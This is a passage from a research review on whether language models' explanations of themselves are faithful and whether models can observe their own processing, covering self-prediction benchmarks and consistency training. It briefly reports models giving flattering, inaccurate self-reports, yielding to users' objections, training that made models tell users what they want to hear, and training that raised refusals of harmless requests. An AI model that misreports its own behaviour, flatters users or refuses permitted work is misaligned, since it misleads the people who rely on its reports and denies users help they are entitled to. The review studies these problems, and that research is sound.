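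### Another model's explanation helps almost as much

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers by giving general facts about the task. If a model writes that chest pain during exercise is a sign of heart disease, that fact helps the observer predict the answers of any model that knows some medicine.

To measure this effect, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models, using only models that had given the same answer to the original question. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. For the Gemma 3 models, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, NSG was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations.

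By this measure, another model's explanation provides about 90% of the benefit, so most of the gain must come from facts about the task or from ways of deciding that the models share. If every model treats chest pain during exercise as a warning sign, an explanation that mentions it could still be accurate for all of them. But a high NSG is weak evidence that an explanation describes anything specific to the model that gave it.

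The remaining few points seem to be specific to the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the altered version, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they read that model's explanation, and incorrectly when they read the other model's. This example doesn't show whether the advantage requires privileged access.

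### The observer's starting point

How much an explanation seems to help also depends on how good the observer was without it. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five observers, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing each improvement by the maximum possible improvement gives NSGs of 34% and 23%, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

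The weaker observers often predicted that the model's answer would change when the question was altered. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. If models give the same answer to about two-thirds of the altered questions, the drop in these errors would account for Qwen3-32B's entire gain. Explanations that named the right criteria may have caused some of the drop, but an observer that knew how often answers change might have achieved part of it without reading any explanation.

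### People become more confident but hardly more accurate

All five observers in that study were models. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using GPT-4's answers to 50 StrategyQA questions. Language models wrote three of the seven altered versions of each question, and the researchers made the other four by changing the question in a specific way. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that people predicted correctly.

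| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Extra fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. The difference is 14 predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. People's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is worrying for someone who relies on a model's explanations at work.

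Participants' written reasons show that they predicted the model's answers well when the altered question fell under a criterion stated in the explanation, but had trouble when the alteration changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one participant reasoned that, since the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

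Explanations helped models predict answers far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker of two model observers and 15 points for the stronger. Part of this difference may arise because the models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, while people always had to guess. If a missing prediction counts as an error, an explanation could raise a model's score just by making it more likely to answer.

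The models were poor substitutes for people. A model observer's yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on StrategyQA almost as well as people agreed with one another, but their observers only had to work out what an explanation implies.

The model observers also had the opposite bias from those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Explanations generally reduced this bias too, which suggests that they do more than lead observers to predict the original answer.

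### The smallest change that would alter the answer

A model can also predict its own answers to altered questions. In 2025, Mayne and colleagues asked seven models to change an input so that their own answer would flip, then checked each model's answer to the changed input in a fresh conversation. The tasks were to predict income from age and education, house prices from size and number of rooms and floors, and heart disease from four features of a patient. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could get the model's answer to every one and find the nearest input with the opposite answer.

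When the models were free to make any change, they nearly always managed to flip the answer. On the income task, an average of 97% of their changes did so. But the changes were often much larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the task allowed (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could make this prediction without knowing anything about o3.

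The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer. On the income task, the success rate fell from 97% to 36%, mostly because the changes were now too small. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of the changes were the smallest possible.

Random variation and difficulty with the arithmetic don't explain these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the unsuccessful changes on the income task also failed under all 50 wordings of the question. When o3 had to pick which of four inputs was closest to a given input, it was right every time.

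DeepSeek-R1 70B seems to have treated the task as predicting another model's answers instead of its own. In 30 samples of its reasoning, it compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but never tried to work out what its own answer would be. It often referred to the decision boundary of some external model. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

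These results are compatible with a positive NSG. An observer can predict many answers to altered questions by knowing only which features matter and in which direction, but finding the smallest change that flips an answer requires knowing where the threshold is. The letting agent's model might correctly report that it compares income with rent but wrongly report that the threshold is three times the rent. Its explanation would still help predict its answers for applicants who earn two or six times the rent. It would fail for applicants near the threshold, and those are the discriminating inputs that a re-execution test needs.

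### Which questions to alter, and how

Altered questions that differ too much from the original can test something other than the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example from the earlier work by Chen and colleagues. A model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights, and the altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention. NSG also fell in the tables of data as the altered rows differed from the original in more features.

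Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, show how much the choice of question can matter. They trained models to write reasoning that helps an observer predict their answers to two kinds of altered question. In one kind, the original question included a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the altered version left it out. To predict whether the answer would change, the observer had to know whether the hint had influenced the model. On a set of logic questions, before training, the observer used gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to detect only 12% of the cases where the hint had influenced the model. After training, the observer detected 87% of such cases and wrongly reported an influence in less than 3% of the others.

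For the other kind, a language model wrote closely related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the observer and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer couldn't succeed by relying on its own knowledge. On two datasets, reading the reasoning improved predictions by only 1.5 points before training and by 2.4 and 3 points after. On two others, predictions improved after training because the model's answers had become more consistent, and so easier to predict even without the reasoning.

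The hint questions test for one influence, which the model either mentions or leaves out, while answers to the related questions could depend on almost anything the model knows. Training on one kind of question didn't help with the other, so a good score on hints is little evidence that a model's explanations will be useful elsewhere.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't help five observer models predict their behaviour on altered inputs. The observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, saw a transcript of a model's behaviour and made predictions with and without its explanation. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ. A table row has only a few features that could matter, so even a short explanation can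 cover most of them, while a transcript has many more.

After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

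## Does an accurate report show that the model can observe its own processing?

Suppose a letting agent's model correctly reports that it approves applicants whose income is at least three times the rent. The model could have observed the comparison inside its own network. It could have inferred the rule from its past decisions, as a colleague with the same records could. Or it could have repeated the rule that letting agents usually apply, which happens to be the one it uses.

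The idea that accurate reports can come from inference or recitation goes back to research on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people judge what would plausibly have caused such a choice, much as an onlooker would, and they are right when the plausible cause is also the real one.

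A report that recites a standard method is wrong whenever the model does something unusual, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1. A report that infers a rule from past decisions can miss a condition that hasn't affected any of them. A model that observed its own processing could avoid both problems, so its reports would be more trustworthy in cases nobody has checked. A re-execution test can't show whether a report was recited, inferred, or observed, because it compares only answers.

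### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

To test for privileged access, researchers usually train two models on examples of the first model's behaviour, then have both predict what the first will do in new cases. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it probably has information that the examples don't contain.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the best-known version. They might show a model the question "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and ask for the second letter of the answer it would give. In a separate conversation, they asked the question itself. If the model answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict the whole answer could just answer the question instead. The model also had to predict without writing out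 any reasoning.

Some predictions of this kind need no self-knowledge. Almost any model could predict the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4. The researchers therefore chose questions that different models tend to answer differently.

After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on sets of questions that weren't in the training. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one model being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

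The trained models also had some information about how likely they were to give each answer. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bat" 10% and "bear" 30%, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer with 70% probability. On questions about sequences of animals, Llama's average error in these probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3, even though the examples in both cases showed only the most likely answer.

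In another experiment, after training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by training the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predictions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So the predictions weren't just memories of facts the model had learned about itself.

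Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model may silently work out that it would answer "Togo" and then pick out the second letter. A whole story is too long to work out this way, which would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer at predicting features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

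Llama can run its own network and GPT-4o can't, so self-simulation would give Llama an advantage in predicting its own answers even if it couldn't observe how it reaches them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism. It matters a great deal for stated procedures, because a model that could silently process a rental application and predict "refuse" might still have no information about which rule led to the refusal.

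In one experiment, which came closer to testing for causes, Binder and colleagues had models predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would influence their answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The models could learn to predict this influence, but they predicted it in themselves no better than another model did.

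### How accurate are models without special training?

Before training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 26.4% of the time in the experiment with letters and other properties, and GPT-4o did so 32.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have worked about as well. Two later benchmarks tested whether a wider range of models can predict themselves without such training.

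In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) observe that a language model can't run itself on a different prompt to see what happens. They gave 15 models three tests.

In the association test, a model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to identify which of several words had been on its list. The best model, o4-mini, classified 63% of the words correctly. Ezra and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but most of the words hadn't been on the lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%. The models usually made the opposite mistake and answered "yes" too often.

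The refusal test used about 1,000 requests, some of them for dangerous or criminal information. Each model predicted whether it would answer a request, then received the request in a separate session. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. In most models' errors, the model predicted that it would refuse and then answered. Each model judged whether its own reply counted as an answer, so some of the mismatch could come from that judgement.

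In the difficulty test, models ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them. The correct ranking put questions the model got right before those it got wrong and, within each group, questions with shorter answers before those with longer ones. Larger models ordered about 70% of question pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%. Models with built-in reasoning did no better than comparable models without it (68.3% and 68.7%), although they answered more of the exam questions correctly.

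These models are now more than a year old. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. For example, models had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, how likely they were to be right, and which part of the prompt mattered most.

Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem with the 50% baseline by subtracting a dummy predictor's score from the model's score. The dummy uses only the overall pattern of the model's behaviour. If edits change a model's answers in 5% of cases, the dummy always predicts "no change" and scores 0.95. A model that scores 0.97 on the same cases has a skill score of 0.02. Current models generally did better than the dummy but were far from perfect. Several smaller models had higher skill scores than some of the strongest ones when predicting whether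 an edit would change their answer.

In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer, 623, to a grade-school maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked about the edited prompt, both models had said their answer wouldn't change.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake that looks like recitation. When asked how likely its code for a programming problem was to use at least one built-in function from a list, it said 92%, reasoning that most programmers would use "max" there. It used one of the listed functions in only one of five attempts. Its account of normal practice was reasonable but predicted its own code poorly.

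### Newer studies find no consistent advantage

Zeng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all open-weight models, to predict their own behaviour. All three improved overall. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but by varying amounts. Training on longer conversations with an AI auditor improved Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on the main benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse.

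The researchers then tested whether the models were using privileged access by having them predict each other. They trained Llama and Qwen to estimate how often an edit would change an answer, and Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. A model's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. However, the comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage for self-prediction.

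*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar test with more varied behaviour. The researchers had an AI agent search models' replies for surprising behaviour and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts.

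The researchers turned experiments like this into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about Qwen, and both models again on questions about Llama. Neither had a clear advantage in predicting itself. All the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. The training also helped Qwen3-8B predict the influence of hints, which it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned something fairly general. But a different model could apparently learn the same thing.

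If a model predicts its own behavior no better than another model does, that doesn't prove it has no privileged access. The training might have failed to bring out information the model has about itself, or the other model might lack that information but be better at the task. The second explanation is less likely if the two models also tie when their roles are swapped, because the more capable model should have a clear advantage when it predicts itself.

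Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether what models say about themselves is specific to them. They ran nine benchmarks on 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. The benchmarks measured how often a model behaved in a particular way, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, and how that rate varied with the situation. Each model then predicted its own rates. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they didn't track them at all.

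| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
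| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about AI in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. The one consistent difference was that models gave more flattering answers about themselves. They gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection on any subject, but it sometimes did.

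On some tests, self-knowledge could add little because the models all behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the variation in which subjects a model found hard was specific to that model. The share was much larger in two tests of whether agents violate policies. There, models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour better than their answers about AI in general (correlations of 0.11 compared with −0.09, and 0.22 compared with 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). Behaviour in these tests was also hard to predict because the models saw only how each interaction began.

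The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'. This is weaker evidence about access to processing than it seems, because the server applies the temperature only after the network has produced its scores. The network would have to infer the temperature from the text it had already written, as an outsider would.

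The main opposing evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The researchers trained models to describe what internal features respond to, and to predict the effects of changing internal activity or removing parts of the input. On all three tasks, a model trained to explain itself did better than another model trained to explain it, even a more capable one. The third task included hints, and the models were again Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has explained why this experiment found an advantage and the one in *Would this change your answer?* didn't.

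The same study found that models explained another model's features better when the two models were more similar. This suggests that privileged access comes in degrees, and that a similar model may have some of it. It also makes the advantage look less like self-observation, because similar networks probably represent information in similar ways. That could help one interpret the other even if neither can observe its own processing.

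### Preferences that a model couldn't guess

To rule out recitation, Plunkett and colleagues instead trained random preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then asked the models to state them.

The preferences belonged to 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher total

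w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where w is the weight of an attribute and a is the option's value on it, adjusted to a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and 60 for ceiling height, and the two condos are equal in every other way. Condo A has values of 0.9 for area and 0.3 for height, which gives −36 + 18 = −18. Condo B has values of 0.2 and 0.5, which gives −8 + 30 = 22. Macbeth therefore chooses condo B even though it is much smaller, so anyone who assumed that he liked space would predict the wrong choice.

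The training data consisted of 50 choices by each character and never included the weights. To check what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 5,000 new choices and used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice as one of the characters and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used.

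| Weights and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reported by the original model without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, reported after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, reported after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights for new characters, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
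| The model's own weights for new characters, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

This is a strong test of accuracy because the researchers knew what the reports should contain. The weights were random, so the models couldn't report them accurately by reciting what most people want in a condo, and the original models' near-zero correlations confirm this. The models also couldn't infer their preferences from their earlier choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation.

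The researchers further trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. But they may have learned something about the format, such as how often weights are negative, as well as how to report their preferences more accurately.

Plunkett and colleagues compared weights instead of running the reported weights on new choices. A rough calculation suggests what a re-execution test would have found. If the options differ at random, two sets of weights with a correlation of r will favour the same option with a probability of about

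1 − arccos(r) / π

Reports with a correlation of r = 0.54 would probably lead to the right choice 68% of the time, and those of the further-trained GPT-4o, with r = 0.74, would probably do so 77% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People may not do much better than the further-trained model, since the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80.

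### Other explanations for the accurate weights

Accurate reports of random weights don't show that the models observed themselves. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may also have given the models a tendency to state the right weights. A model that learns to choose small condos for Macbeth might associate Macbeth with small condos, and this association could shape both its choices and its description of his tastes. The description would then be accurate even though the model hadn't observed the process behind its choices.

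GPT-4o could also have inferred the weights from its own outputs without any of them appearing in the conversation. If models can simulate their answers to short questions, as Binder and colleagues suggest, it might have considered a few possible condos and noticed which ones it favoured. The study doesn't test this.

The results also don't show that the model has privileged access to its own processing. An outside observer who saw the model's choices could estimate the weights statistically, as the researchers did, and would probably do so more accurately than the model. To show privileged access, the model would have to report something that an observer couldn't work out from the same choices.

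The improvement for new characters is useful because nobody trained those preferences into the model, but it is weaker evidence against recitation than the result for random weights. If GPT-4o chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, its choice probably reflects common ideas about him and about cereal, and its report could reflect the same ideas. Another model might have guessed the weights just as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

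### Training a model's reports and behaviour to agree

*Self-CTRL* trains a model's descriptions of its own behaviour and the behaviour itself to match, instead of testing whether they already do. REMUL did something similar with reasoning, by rewarding a model when other models reached its answer from its partial reasoning.

In each round of training, the model describes how it handles a type of request and, separately, responds to a request of that type. It does each task without access to its output from the other. A program or another model then scores how well the two match. Researchers can use the score to train only the descriptions, only the responses, or both.

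They first tried this with 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of landing heads. They trained a model to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin but gave it the correct probabilities for only half of them. The model could then imitate the other 50 fairly well, but it couldn't state their probabilities. They then trained the model to describe 40 of those coins in a way that matched its own flips, and kept the remaining ten for testing.

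R² is 1 if the stated probabilities match the flips perfectly and 0 if they are no better than giving the average for every coin. On the ten test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had received the correct probabilities for all the other coins scored 0.62, so training on agreement worked about as well as supplying those probabilities. Ten coins is a small test, though. An observer could also have estimated each probability by counting heads, so this result doesn't show privileged access either.

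The second experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of how it handles harmful requests. Before training, it described itself as not responding to requests that invoke discrimination, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-western thinkers. The researchers used another model to write requests that Llama should refuse if its descriptions were true. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after the researchers trained its descriptions. It almost always complied with requests that it would accept according to its new descriptions.

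Training Llama's responses instead cut the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded from 15% to 0.5%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from about 1% to about 10%. Its descriptions also became less useful for predicting whether it would refuse borderline requests. Their normalized simulatability gain fell from −0.09 to −0.29, while training the descriptions raised it to 0.81.

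Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a general case for this kind of training. Developers normally judge each of a model's outputs separately, so they may not notice when two reasonable-looking outputs contradict each other. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two outputs agree is often easier than specifying the right output in advance, and that models can do much of the checking. They distinguish training a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from training its behaviour to fit its descriptions, and expect progress on one to help the other.

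The Llama results only partly support that expectation. Training the responses lowered the simulatability gain, but it raised from 36% to 62% the share of newly written requests that Llama refused as predicted. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach agreement in unhelpful ways, and that training for consistency may make it less flexible. They cite an experiment in which such training made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

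### Did the report change, or the behaviour?

If a model's reports match its behavior more often after training, that doesn't show whether training changed the reports or the behavior. Suppose the letting agent's model says it requires an income of three times the rent but actually requires four times. The table shows how different kinds of training could affect the case of an applicant who earns 3.5 times the rent.

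| | Stated rule | Verdict under the stated rule | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | At least three times the rent | Approve | Refuse |
| The report moved | At least four times the rent | Refuse | Refuse |
| The behaviour moved | At least three times the rent | Approve | Approve |

A re-execution test after training would show agreement in both of the last two rows. If the report changed, the agent now has a better account of the decisions the model was already making. If the behaviour changed, the model now follows the rule it had been stating, which may be what the agent wants. But its report still misdescribes the decisions it made before training, so an applicant who asks why it refused her last month would get the wrong reason.

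To find out whether training changed the model's reports or its behaviour, a researcher can save the reports and direct answers from before training and compare them with new ones on the same inputs. If the new reports predict the old answers better than the old reports did, the reports have moved towards the behaviour. If the old reports predict the new answers better than they predicted the old ones, the behaviour has moved towards the reports. Both can happen at once. The researcher should run each question several times to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of training.

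Training only a model's descriptions of its behaviour can still change the behaviour, because the same network produces both. *Self-CTRL* added a penalty to keep Llama's responses from changing while its descriptions were trained, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded still fell somewhat. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

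Training a model to give explanations that help observers predict its answers, as Hase and Potts did, could make the answers themselves easier to predict without improving the explanations. One could test for this by checking whether observers who don't see the explanations predict the answers better after training than before.

Agreement can also rise because the report becomes too vague to contradict. In early versions of *Self-CTRL*, the model often ended up saying that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which almost any response fits under some interpretation. The researchers reduced the problem by asking for specific conditions and by using several judges with different ethical views, who were likely to disagree about whether a response followed a vague rule. They also found that the training data has to include requests on both sides of the rule. Qwen3-8B complied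 with so many requests that there were few refusals to test its descriptions against, so a vague description could score as well as a precise one.
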